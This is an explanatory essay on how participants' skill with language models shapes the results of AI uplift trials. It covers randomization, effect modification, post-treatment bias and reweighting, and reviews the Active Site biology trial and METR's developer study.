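# How participants' skill with language models affects estimates of AI uplift

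## What an uplift trial measures and where user skill enters

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, the gain in people's performance on a task caused by access to an AI model. Researchers give some participants a language model, leave the rest with the resources they would use without one, and compare how well the groups perform. Most of these studies are randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the model.

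For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants and covered biology, software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and social science. Seven of the 16 examined, in some form, how much a model could help an attacker. As the interviewers note, the name "uplift study" is slightly misleading because not every study finds that access to a model improves performance.

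*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting senses of "uplift". The UK's AI safety institute associated the word with harmful tasks and bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. In the broad sense, uplift is a gain in human performance from access to AI, which covers both biosecurity trials and workplace experiments.

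### Why developers and governments use uplift studies

Developers can test a model more cheaply with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions whose answers are scored. For some years, benchmarks were enough to judge the risk in biology, because while models answered worse than experts, a developer had grounds to say that they added little danger. That argument no longer holds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in a February 2026 post that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

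A high score on a test of the model alone does not prove that the model would help a layperson in a laboratory. It shows what the model can answer when an examiner asks it a well-formed question, but a layperson may never ask that question, or may not manage to act on the answer. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares this gap to the one between memorizing a driver's manual and driving. An uplift study tests people as they use the model.

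Developers have also made promises that only a comparison of this kind can check. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of them. OpenAI promised to track whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help beyond what people would have had anyway) to novices trying to create biological threats. Anthropic pledged to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google made a similar promise about serious cyberattacks. The companies measure these effects in incompatible ways, so their results are hard to compare.

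Governments also have an interest in uplift studies. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. These laws concern evaluation in general, and uplift studies are one form of it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lists uplift studies among the institute's methods for testing models.

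Much of this work concerns novices, because many people regard lack of laboratory experience as a barrier to biological misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak warn against relying on that barrier. An uplift trial is one way to measure how much of it a model removes, and the result can change risk estimates substantially. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused disease outbreak.

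### Comparing the two arms

A harmless classroom exercise shows how the comparison works. A beginner is trying to copy a short piece of DNA with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a standard technique that repeatedly heats and cools a tube of ingredients. To check the result, the beginner runs the product through a slab of gel, where DNA shows up as glowing bands. The reference sample produced bands, but the beginner's lane is blank. The beginner has until the end of the next day to find the fault and get a visible band.

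Suppose researchers recruit 240 such beginners and randomly assign them to two arms of 120. The treatment arm gets a language model and the internet, while the control arm gets only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial by Active Site that had this structure. Because the assignment is random, neither arm should start with many more careful or talented beginners than the other, so a large difference between the arms at the end probably comes from the model.

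The control arm keeps internet access because a safety decision depends on what the model adds to what people can already find online. A search engine, for example, already turns up dozens of pages on blank gels. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that any control group will have some technology available. An uplift figure is therefore always relative to that technology, and the same model would show greater uplift if the control arm had only a textbook.

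Say that 48 of the 120 people in the control arm get their band, which is 40%, and 72 of the 120 in the treatment arm do, which is 60%. Uplift is then 20 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide one figure by the other:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

Here U is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. The ratio makes it easier to compare tasks that use different scoring scales, but it doesn't show the starting point. A rise from 2% to 4% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give U = 2. If nobody in the control arm succeeds and somebody in the treatment arm does, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning flag because the model has given people an ability they did not have.

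Researchers in such a trial hand out access to the model. What the participants then do with it is largely up to them.

### Four parts of AI proficiency

Two beginners with the same blank gel and the same model can get very different help because they differ in AI proficiency, which is how well a person gets useful results from a language model. Education researchers have long used a related concept, AI literacy. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) quotes a standard definition, which includes the ability to evaluate AI critically and to communicate and collaborate with it effectively. A later version for generative AI adds the ability to assess its outputs. For an uplift trial, it helps to separate AI proficiency into four parts.

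The most obvious difference in skill comes from prior experience. A beginner in the trial's subject who has used a chatbot daily for a year knows that it accepts photographs, that it often helps to start a new conversation when the current one gets muddled, and roughly which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. A first-time user has to spend part of the trial learning this. A researcher at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. This is a practitioner's expectation rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a trial's result could depend heavily on how much participants have already learned about using AI.

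Prompting fluency is skill at presenting a problem to the model, which includes choosing the right feature, such as image upload. One beginner asks only why the experiment failed and gets a general list of things that can go wrong with PCR. Another uploads a photograph of the gel, mentions that the reference bands are visible, names the kit and gives the temperature settings. Visible reference bands mean that the gel and the stain worked, so the model can limit its answer to problems with the reaction itself.

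Checking answers matters because models make mistakes. Suppose the model recommends a temperature that contradicts the kit's instruction sheet. A trusting beginner sets the machine to it and wastes an afternoon, while a warier one compares the two figures, asks the model to explain the difference, and perhaps asks a second model.

Persistence also matters when the first suggestion fails and the lane is blank again. Some participants return to the model with the new result, which is informative because it rules out one cause. Others decide that the model is no use and go back to watching videos. Persistence is harder to isolate than the other parts of AI proficiency, because a stubborn person will also search the web for longer, which would help in the control arm too. Only the willingness to keep working with the model after a poor answer belongs to AI proficiency.

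A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Someone may have drafted emails with a chatbot every day for a year without ever checking what it wrote. A questionnaire that covers only frequency of use could still rank that person as highly proficient.

### AI proficiency and domain skill

Skill with language models is different from domain skill, which is skill at the task itself, such as knowing how to do PCR. When a biology trial describes its participants as novices, the word usually refers to domain skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) defines novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Under that definition, a computer science student who works with language models all day but has never worked in a lab can be a novice, while a lab technician with thirty years of experience who has never used a chatbot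 would not be.

Domain skill tends to raise the scores of both groups, whereas AI proficiency tends to widen the gap between them, which is the trial's measure of uplift. The technician would do well in either arm, probably guessing at once that somebody forgot an ingredient. The student's fluency with models helps mainly in the treatment arm, because the control arm has no model to use.

Subject knowledge and skill with language models overlap when a participant checks an answer. The technician would spot an implausible temperature immediately, while the student would have to think of looking at the instruction sheet. But the student can also check in ways that need no biology, and researchers can record the two skills separately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists domain expertise and AI literacy as distinct dimensions on which a study should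 define its population. Hong and colleagues recorded prior experience with biology and with language models separately.

### One figure for the model and its users

METR wrote in its February 2026 post that trials of this kind measure a model's maximum capability combined with "participants' ability to use it". The trial yields one number, which does not separate the two.

Suppose that 40 of the 120 people in the PCR trial's treatment arm are practised users of language models and 80 are not. Of the practised users, 32 (80%) get their band, and of the others, 40 (50%) do. That gives the 72 successes reported above, a rate of 60%, which is an uplift of 20 points over the control arm's 40%. If the researchers had recruited only unpractised users, they would have measured an uplift of 10 points for the same model on the same task, and with only practised users they would have measured 40. These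 figures assume that practice with a chatbot makes no difference to people who have only the internet. A reader who sees only the 20-point uplift cannot tell whether it came from skilled people using a middling model or unskilled people using a strong one.

Evaluators who test a model without participants face a similar problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that identical models can perform very differently on the same task depending on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to draw out a model's capabilities. Specialists handle elicitation in those tests and may spend weeks on it, whereas uplift trials leave it to the participants, many of whom are learning how to do it during the trial.

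Researchers also cannot simply subtract the user's contribution, because the amount of skill a person needs depends on the model. If the beginner types only that the experiment failed, a better model may respond with a question about whether the reference bands appeared, which elicits the detail a skilled user would have included unprompted. Weak prompting then reduces uplift less than it would have with an older model.

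Active Site's trial found no significant effect on completing the core laboratory tasks. To help interpret this result, METR suggested, as one hypothesis among several, that participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well and that other developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. METR still considered the result good evidence that risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. It added that nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate the effect of AI outside them.

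### Errors in both directions

When a trial's participants are less skilled with language models than the people who might misuse them, the trial makes the model look safer than it is. For example, a developer that sees an uplift of 10 points may decide that stronger safeguards can wait, even though a practised user would gain 40. This mistake is worst when the developer lets people download the model, because it can't recall those copies, whereas it can still tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers.

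Unusually skilled participants produce the opposite error. Volunteers for an AI study may well be enthusiasts, whose results overstate what ordinary people could do with the same model. An employer relying on those results might buy the system for its whole workforce and see little of the expected gain. In biosecurity, an inflated estimate could lead a developer to tighten its filters more than the risk warrants, so that they refuse legitimate scientific questions.

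The appropriate level of participant skill depends on whom the trial is meant to represent. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the meaning of uplift should follow from an explicit risk model, a description of who might do harm and with what resources. Similarly, the EU's code of practice for AI developers says that elicitation should match the capabilities of potential misuse actors, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). An attacker with a year to prepare has time to become good at using a model, so a sample of practised users may be the right stand-in for that person, even though it would be a poor guide to the general public.

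The choice is harder because people keep learning after a model's release. One researcher who spoke to Paskov and colleagues complained that studies often conflate how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it a few years after launch, when they are much more skilled. Safety decisions often depend on the later performance. The 20-point figure in the PCR trial describes the beginners as they are today, and what the same model could do for them in two years depends on how many of the 80 unpractised users learn to work like the other 40.

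## Causal theory: when user skill biases an estimate and when it changes its meaning

An uplift trial can be accurate for its participants but inaccurate for other people. In the PCR exercise, a trial of only unpractised users would find an uplift of 10 points, which would be correct for them and wrong only if someone applied it to practised users.

User skill can also bias an estimate, making it wrong for the participants themselves. This happens when the people with the model differ from the people without it in ways that affect the result. Researchers who confuse the two problems may try to correct a sound estimate or trust a biased one.

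### Potential outcomes and average uplift

Each participant in a trial has two possible results. Y(1) is how the person would do on the task with the model, and Y(0) is how the same person would do without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and the person's own uplift is the difference between them:

uplift for one person = Y(1) − Y(0)

On a pass-or-fail task, success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A person's uplift is 1 if they would succeed only with the model, 0 if they would get the same result either way, and −1 if they would succeed only without it.

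Nobody can observe a single person's uplift, because each participant does the task either with the model or without it. A second attempt would not help much, because the participant would no longer be a beginner. This difficulty is usually called the "fundamental problem of causal inference" (*A survey of methodologies on causal inference methods in meta-analyses*).

Researchers can still estimate an average. When participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model, the treatment arm's average score is roughly what all participants would have averaged with it, and the control arm's is roughly what they would have averaged without it. The difference between the two estimates the average uplift. Very different individual effects can produce the same average. An average uplift of 10 points could mean that the model helped 10% of people and harmed nobody, or that it helped 30%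 and harmed 20%.

To see where user skill comes in, sort the participants by skill level, s. Write p(s) for the share of participants at each level and uplift(s) for the average uplift among them. Then:

average uplift = Σ p(s) × uplift(s)

Σ means adding up the products for all the skill levels. The formula applies to uplift in percentage points. The ratio U also depends on the mix of participants, but to average it correctly, a researcher has to give more weight to groups that succeed more often without the model.

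### Skill as an effect modifier

Suppose the task is harder than fixing a blank gel, so that only 10% of people manage it without a model, whatever their skill with models. With the model, 15% of less skilled users and 40% of highly skilled users succeed. The uplift is 5 percentage points for less skilled users and 30 for highly skilled users.

Two teams now test this model. One team's participants are 20% highly skilled:

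(0.2 × 30) + (0.8 × 5) = 10 points

The other team happens to recruit at a technology company, where 80% are highly skilled:

(0.8 × 30) + (0.2 × 5) = 25 points

Both teams used the same model and task, and each correctly measured the average uplift for its own participants. Skill is an effect modifier here, meaning that the size of the effect depends on it. Skill would be a confounder if it differed between the groups compared and also affected the outcome, because its effect could then be mistaken for the model's. In the technology company's trial, 80% of the treatment arm and about 80% of the control arm are highly skilled, so skill cannot account for the gap between the arms.

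Researchers can get an unbiased estimate of average uplift without measuring participants' AI proficiency, as long as they assign access to the model at random, participants stay to the end, and people in the control arm neither use the model nor pick up tips from those who have it. They still need to measure proficiency to know what level of user skill the average reflects.

Some of the literature on uplift trials blurs this distinction. Paskov and colleagues warn that differences in AI literacy can become a confounder when one arm has more skilled users than the other or when researchers do not control for skill. They are right about the first case, but in a sound randomized trial, failing to control for skill does not make it a confounder, because randomization spreads the variation in skill over both arms. Their other warning, that estimates may fail to generalize when participants' skill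 doesn't match that of the population of interest, applies much more widely.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes that, to avoid overreach, a result should name the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. "Among technology workers, four-fifths of them practised users, access to the model raised success on this task by 25 points over internet access alone" comes much closer to this standard than "The model gives an uplift of 25 points."

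### Chance imbalance in small trials

Randomization balances the arms only on average, so a small trial can easily end up with too many skilled users in one arm by chance.

If participants come from a population in which half of people are highly skilled, the true average uplift is 17.5 points. A treatment arm of only five people has a 37.5% chance of including at most one highly skilled person or at least four. With four, the expected success rate in the treatment arm is 35% and the apparent uplift is 25 points. With one, the expected rate is 20% and the apparent uplift is 10 points. In very small trials, chance differences in participants' skill can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the two teams' results.

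The general size of the problem follows from a short calculation. Highly skilled users of the model succeed 25 percentage points more often than less skilled ones (40% against 15%). For a treatment arm of n people, the standard deviation of the estimate that comes from the arm's skill mix alone is:

25 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

This is about 5.6 points with 5 people treated and about 1.4 points with 77. The control arm's mix makes no difference in this example, because both kinds of people succeed 10% of the time without the model. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* states the general rule that a chance imbalance in a characteristic matters only if the characteristic is associated with the outcome.

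Researchers disagree about whether a chance imbalance between groups counts as bias. *The Epistemology behind Covariate Adjustment* (2024) argues that it cannot be evidence of bias, since a procedure that guaranteed balance would not be random. It recommends replication, because random imbalances even out over repeated trials. By contrast, Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, define confounding by how the groups actually differ, so it can be present even when assignment was completely random. If one arm is older, for example, some of the difference in deaths will be due to age, no matter how the imbalance arose.

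Specifying which average is meant resolves much of this dispute. Johansson and Nordin (2020), in *Inference in experiments conditional on observed imbalances in covariates*, show that the simple difference between the arms is unbiased when averaged over all possible random assignments. Given the assignment that actually occurred, it is off by roughly the imbalance in a characteristic multiplied by that characteristic's influence on the outcome. They give the example of a vaccine that may work less well in older people. If the treated group happens to be a year older, the fact that it could equally have been a year younger doesn't correct that trial's estimate.

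A safety team that has run one trial and found four skilled users among its five treated participants is in the same position. It knows that its estimate of 25 points is probably too high, and it may have to make a decision before anyone can replicate the trial. The team should adjust for skill, ideally by a method chosen in advance. Johansson and Nordin report the worry that researchers who adjust only after seeing an imbalance may try several analyses and keep the one they like. Researchers can also prevent the imbalance through stratified randomization, which groups participants by skill and then assigns them randomly within each group. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) shows that this removes the error from the characteristic used for grouping.

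Still, skill imbalance accounts for little of the unreliability of small trials. With five people in each arm, the estimate in this example has a total standard deviation of about 24 points, mostly because of luck in who succeeds. Perfect balance on skill would reduce that to about 23 points. With 77 people in each arm, perfect balance would reduce the standard deviation from 6.1 points to 6.0. As Greenland and Robins point out, a properly calculated confidence interval already includes the uncertainty from chance imbalance, so a small trial's wide interval is a better reason for caution than the suspicion that one arm was better at prompting.

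### When people choose for themselves or drop out

Outside a randomized trial, people usually decide for themselves whether to use a model, and those who use it tend to be better at it. Suppose half of a company's staff use the model for the harder task. Highly skilled people make up 80% of the users and 20% of the non-users. The users succeed 35% of the time and the non-users 10%, a gap of 25 points. If everybody used the model, the average uplift would be only 17.5 points.

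The 25-point figure is still correct for those who chose to use the model, because in this example both groups would do equally well without it. Greenland and Robins call such groups partially exchangeable, since they would have the same average result under one condition but not the other. The figure is too high as an estimate for the staff as a whole.

People who are good with chatbots may also be better at searching the web, which would help them succeed without the model too. Suppose that highly skilled people succeed 20% of the time without the model and 50% with it, so their uplift is still 30 points. The users now succeed 43% of the time and the non-users 12%, a gap of 31 points, but the true uplift for the users is still 25. The other 6 points come from an advantage the users would have had without the model, so skill confounds that part of the gap.

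A randomized trial can develop the same fault if more people leave one arm than the other. In a hypothetical trial, half of the participants in the treatment arm are highly skilled, and half of the less skilled ones get frustrated with the model and leave. About 32% of those who remain succeed. If nobody leaves the control arm, a researcher who analyses only the people who finished will report an uplift of about 22 percentage points instead of 17.5. Counting people who gave up as failures avoids this, because it compares the arms as they were randomly assigned. The result then describes the effect of giving people access to the model, including the possibility that they give up on the task.

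An experiment on programmers shows how these problems can occur together. In August 2025, METR (2026) began its second study of how AI tools affect experienced open-source developers. The 57 participants described tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the earlier study and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR believes the true speedup is probably larger.

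Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR thinks it is therefore missing many of the most active adopters, who may also be among the most proficient. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Both kinds of selection happened before randomization, so they change which developers and tasks the average describes but do not bias the comparison between the two conditions.

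Unfinished tasks are more damaging to the comparison. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they could not use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest by hand, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is, so the estimated benefit of AI is too small. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing people and tasks. The main problem with its figures is therefore the unusual selection of developers and work, which a larger study of the same design would not fix.

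### Heavy and light users in the treatment arm

A trial randomizes who gets access to the model, but participants decide how much to use it. Researchers often have logs of this use and may want to compare heavy users with light ones, but randomization does not protect that comparison as it does the comparison between the arms.

Suppose that the number of prompts has no effect on success in the harder task. Half the treatment arm is highly skilled, and 80% of the highly skilled people send many prompts, compared with 20% of the less skilled people. Heavy users then succeed 35% of the time and light users 20%. Heavy use would appear in the logs to raise success by 15 percentage points, although the whole difference comes from skill. The error can also go in the other direction, because people who are stuck send more prompts than people who solve the problem at once. Heavy use may therefore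 be associated with failure even when every prompt helps. The same caution applies to token counts, which Active Site recorded in its trial and which measure how much text passes between user and model.

The number of prompts is a post-treatment variable, which means researchers measure it after assignment and the treatment may have changed it. Such variables also cause problems in comparisons between the arms. Suppose half the participants in a different trial are stubborn and half give up easily. Without the model, the stubborn participants keep working and 20% of them succeed, while the others quit and fail, so 10% succeed overall. With the model, everyone keeps working, and 30% of the stubborn participants and 10% of the others succeed, or 20% overall. The uplift is 10 percentage points, both overall and within each group.

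Now suppose the researchers count only participants who kept working, to compare people who made a real effort. In the control arm, this leaves the stubborn participants, 20% of whom succeed. In the treatment arm, it leaves everyone, and 20% of them succeed too. The measured uplift is zero. The model kept less persistent people working, so the treatment group includes them and the control group doesn't.

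The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing people who have the same value of a post-treatment variable generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged for each person. Prompts sent to the study's model can't meet this condition, because people in the control arm have no model to prompt.

The mistake is common even among experienced researchers. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) examined 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. Of these, 46.7% controlled for a variable that the treatment might have affected, or dropped participants based on one. In 12% of the 75 studies, the study's own analysis showed that the treatment had affected the variable. Montgomery and colleagues warn that the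 resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

Some advice on uplift trials could lead researchers into this error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists "AI usage patterns" among the subgroups that researchers should plan to analyse. It also recommends recording how much effort participants make and reporting results with and without controls for time. The result without controls is the average uplift, but the result with controls is harder to interpret, because a model may help people partly by keeping them at the task, and controlling for time removes that part of the benefit. Researchers can still use usage logs to describe what people did and to find explanations to test in a later experiment.

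Measuring user skill before assignment is safer, because the treatment cannot yet have affected it. But asking questions beforehand can change how people respond to the treatment (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*). For example, a questionnaire about checking a chatbot's answers might remind participants to check them.

### Carrying a result over to another population

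If researchers have measured skill beforehand, they can use the average-uplift formula to estimate uplift for a different group of people. They keep the uplift at each skill level and replace the trial's mix of skill levels with the new group's. If uplift is 30 points for highly skilled participants and 5 points for the rest, a trial with 80% highly skilled participants finds an average of 25 points. For a population in which only 20% are highly skilled, the estimate is (0.2 × 30) + (0.8 × 5), or 10 points.

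Statisticians often do this by giving each participant a weight, which is the share of people like them in the target population divided by the share in the trial. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a simulated medical trial of 150 people. A genetic mutation makes the treatment work better, and 75% of the participants have it, compared with 30% of the target population. People with the mutation therefore get a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.75, or 0.4, and people without it get 0.70 ÷ 0.25, or 2.8. In the simulations, the unweighted trial overstated the treatment's benefit to the target population, and reweighting corrected the error on average.

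Reweighting assumes that the trial's original comparison is unbiased, because it does not correct a biased one. It also assumes that every kind of person in the target population had a chance to be in the trial. If the trial recruited no first-time chatbot users, reweighting cannot estimate how they would have done.

The most demanding assumption is that people at the same skill level get the same uplift, on average, in the trial and in the target population. This fails if the two groups also differ in something else that affects uplift. The people most skilled with language models might be computer science students in the trial but laboratory technicians, who can judge a model's suggestions about chemistry, in the target population. *Estimating subgroup effects in generalizability and transportability analyses* (2021) warns of this problem, which affects results for a single subgroup as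 well as overall averages. In this example, researchers would have to reweight by domain skill too.

Adjusting for every recorded characteristic can make a reweighted estimate less precise. Colnet and colleagues show that this happens when a characteristic differs between the trial and target populations but does not alter the effect. Even the right weights can reduce precision. Suppose 80 of a trial's 100 participants are highly skilled, but only 20% of the target population is. Each of the 20 less skilled participants then gets four times their original weight, so those 20 people, perhaps 10 in each arm, carry 80% of the total weight.

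Whether skill appears to raise or lower uplift can also depend on whether uplift is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose that access to a model takes less skilled people from 10% to 30% and highly skilled people from 40% to 70%. The highly skilled gain more in percentage points (30 against 20) but less as a ratio (1.75 against 3). *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification* notes that the direction of such a difference can depend on the measure. A researcher who assumes that uplift at each skill level carries over must therefore say which measure of uplift they are using.

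Changing the mix of tasks and developers can substantially change an estimate from real data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post, averages METR's data over other mixes and gets a speedup of about 20%, compared with about 6% overall. The post deliberately uses values that favour a high speedup, so the 20% illustrates how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

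Reweighting may not correctly predict how uplift will change as people get better at using AI. For example, if the share of highly skilled users rises from 20% to 80%, the formula gives a rise in uplift from 10 points to 25, but the actual change could be different.

That prediction also assumes that skill itself causes the greater uplift. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* distinguishes between an effect that differs among people with different characteristics and an effect that would change if someone altered one of those characteristics. The highly skilled users in a trial may also be quick learners or unusually patient. A prompting course might teach other people the same techniques without giving them those qualities, so uplift would rise by less than the formula implies. Researchers would have to assign the training at random to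 find out how much it adds.

### Splitting the credit between model and user

Uplift depends on both the model and its users, but the model's share of it has a single value only if the two contributions add together. They don't add when a better model helps skilled users more than unskilled ones. The following figures show the uplift from two imaginary models, where the newer one multiplies uplift by 2.5 and high skill multiplies it by 6.

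| | Less skilled users | Highly skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 points | 12 points |
| Newer model | 5 points | 30 points |

Going from less skilled users with the older model to highly skilled users with the newer one raises uplift by 28 points. Changing the model first adds 3 points (from 2 to 5), and changing skill then adds 25. Changing skill first adds 10 points (from 2 to 12), and changing the model then adds 18. The model's share of the improvement is therefore 11% or 64%, depending on the order, and the data give no reason to prefer either order. The average of the two shares is 37.5%, but this figure reflects a convention for dividing credit rather than a property of the model.

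Removing one factor at a time does not divide the uplift between the model and skill, because the shares add up to more than 100%. A highly skilled user who loses the newer model loses all 30 points. Replacing that user with a less skilled one removes 25 of the 30 points. By this method, the model accounts for 100% of the uplift and skill for 83%.

One possible reply is to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so that the model's share of the improvement is about 34% in either order. This works only if the two factors multiply exactly, and it fails when the starting uplift is zero, as it is for people with no model. A safety decision also depends on how many more people would succeed, which is measured in percentage points.

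Statisticians might instead ask how much of the variation in uplift comes from each factor. Suppose half the people at each skill level use each model. With the figures above, if half the population is highly skilled, differences in skill account for 65% of the variation and differences between the models for 23%. If 95% are highly skilled, skill accounts for 16% and the models for 81%. Skill accounts for less because it varies less across the population, even though the models and the effect of skill on each person are unchanged.

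Geneticists have argued over the same issue when dividing variation in human traits between genes and environment. *Diversity and its causes* recounts the biologist Richard Lewontin's objection that any such division depends on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments" in the population sampled. Northcott extends Lewontin's critique and argues that analysis of variance, the standard technique for making this division, is poorly suited to measuring the strength of causes.

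Questions that hold one factor fixed have definite answers. A developer deciding whether to release the newer model can take users' skill as given and ask how much the newer model would add, which is 3 points for less skilled users and 18 for highly skilled ones. An employer who has already bought a model can ask what it would gain by training less skilled staff. If training makes them highly skilled, the gain is 10 points with the older model and 25 with the newer one.

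## Misuse trials: what they recorded about participants' AI skill

Researchers can control for participants' AI skill in an existing trial only if someone recorded it. Trials of whether models would help an attacker have done this unevenly. The largest laboratory trial so far measured biology experience with questions about five areas, scored out of 30. Its only measure of AI experience is a self-report on a scale the paper doesn't describe.

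### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran this trial from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare and either brief or limited to about ten people. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant experience, four-fifths of them undergraduates. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The 76 people in the control arm could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The 77 in the treatment arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

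The participants attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core of the work needed to build a virus. Four people in the treatment arm and five in the control arm completed all three, which was the main outcome.

| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
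| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 7% | 10% |

With so few successes, the main comparison is very imprecise. The treatment arm's success rate was 0.79 times the control arm's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

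Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimate that access to the models would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). People with models also got further through tasks they did not finish, and as a group they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The most likely interpretation is that the models gave a modest benefit, though the data don't rule out no benefit.

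Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. But the treatment could have changed attendance, so the figures for all 153 participants are safer to rely on.

### How the trial dealt with AI skill

Before randomization, all participants took a four-hour course on using language models, meant to give them a common baseline. It covered prompting, image and document features, and ways to guard against invented answers, but used no examples from the study's tasks. The estimate of 1.4 therefore applies to laboratory novices with at least a short introduction to the models. The course probably also narrowed the differences in skill that a subgroup analysis relies on, but the paper reports no test of what participants learned, so the amount of narrowing is unknown.

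Active Site stratified its randomization by whether participants preferred the morning or afternoon session, to ensure enough laboratory space, and not by AI proficiency. With 77 people in the treatment arm, a chance imbalance in skill would probably have had little effect on the results, but readers cannot check for one because the paper's baseline tables omit prior experience with models. The tables compare the arms on age, education, biology experience, self-confidence and perfectionism. The closest measure they include is a questionnaire on how useful and easy to use people find language models, on which the control arm averaged 3.9 out of 5 and the treatment arm 3.8. These ratings measure attitude and may not reflect skill, since a person may find a chatbot easy to use because they have never caught its mistakes.

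The timing of the self-report on AI experience is also a problem. The paper's diagram of the trial puts the baseline surveys at session 5, although randomization came before session 1. If those surveys included the question about AI experience, people in the treatment arm had already spent up to four sessions, or 16 hours, with some of the best models available. Some may have counted those sessions as experience, and others may have discovered that they were less expert than they had thought. In both cases, the treatment would have partly shaped their answers. The paper does not give a separate date for the question, so participants may have answered it at enrolment instead.

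Hong and colleagues counted 40% of the treatment arm as never uploading an image, although the course had taught them how and a photograph can show a model something a novice can't describe. The count excludes uploads to Claude, whose exported data did not include files, so some of the 40% may have uploaded images only to Claude. Claude accounted for about a quarter of the text the treatment arm generated.

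### Why the null results are weak evidence

Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit of access to models depended on participants' prior experience with them and found no clear sign that it did (P = 0.12). They specified the test before learning who was in which arm, and ran it only for cell culture because too few people completed the later tasks.

The estimate leans towards smaller gains for experienced users. The odds ratio (the odds of success with models divided by the odds without them) was multiplied by 0.57 for each additional standard deviation of self-reported experience, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 1.16. People who reported more AI experience did slightly better at cell culture in the control arm and slightly worse in the treatment arm, though chance could easily explain either pattern.

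In the PCR exercise, the model multiplied the odds of success by 6 for practised users and by 1.5 for the rest, a difference equivalent to a factor of 1.92 per standard deviation of skill. A test as imprecise as Active Site's would detect a difference of that size only about 44% of the time. However, 1.92 is well above the interval's upper limit of 1.16, so if the self-reports had measured skill accurately, they would be evidence against a difference that large, at least for cell culture.

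Self-reported experience may be only weakly correlated with skill. If the correlation were 0.2, a true factor of 1.92 would appear in the data as roughly 1.14, which is inside the interval. The four-hour course would have shrunk the observed factor further by helping the least experienced people catch up. The sample, mostly Boston-area undergraduates in 2025, may also have included few people who had never used a chatbot.

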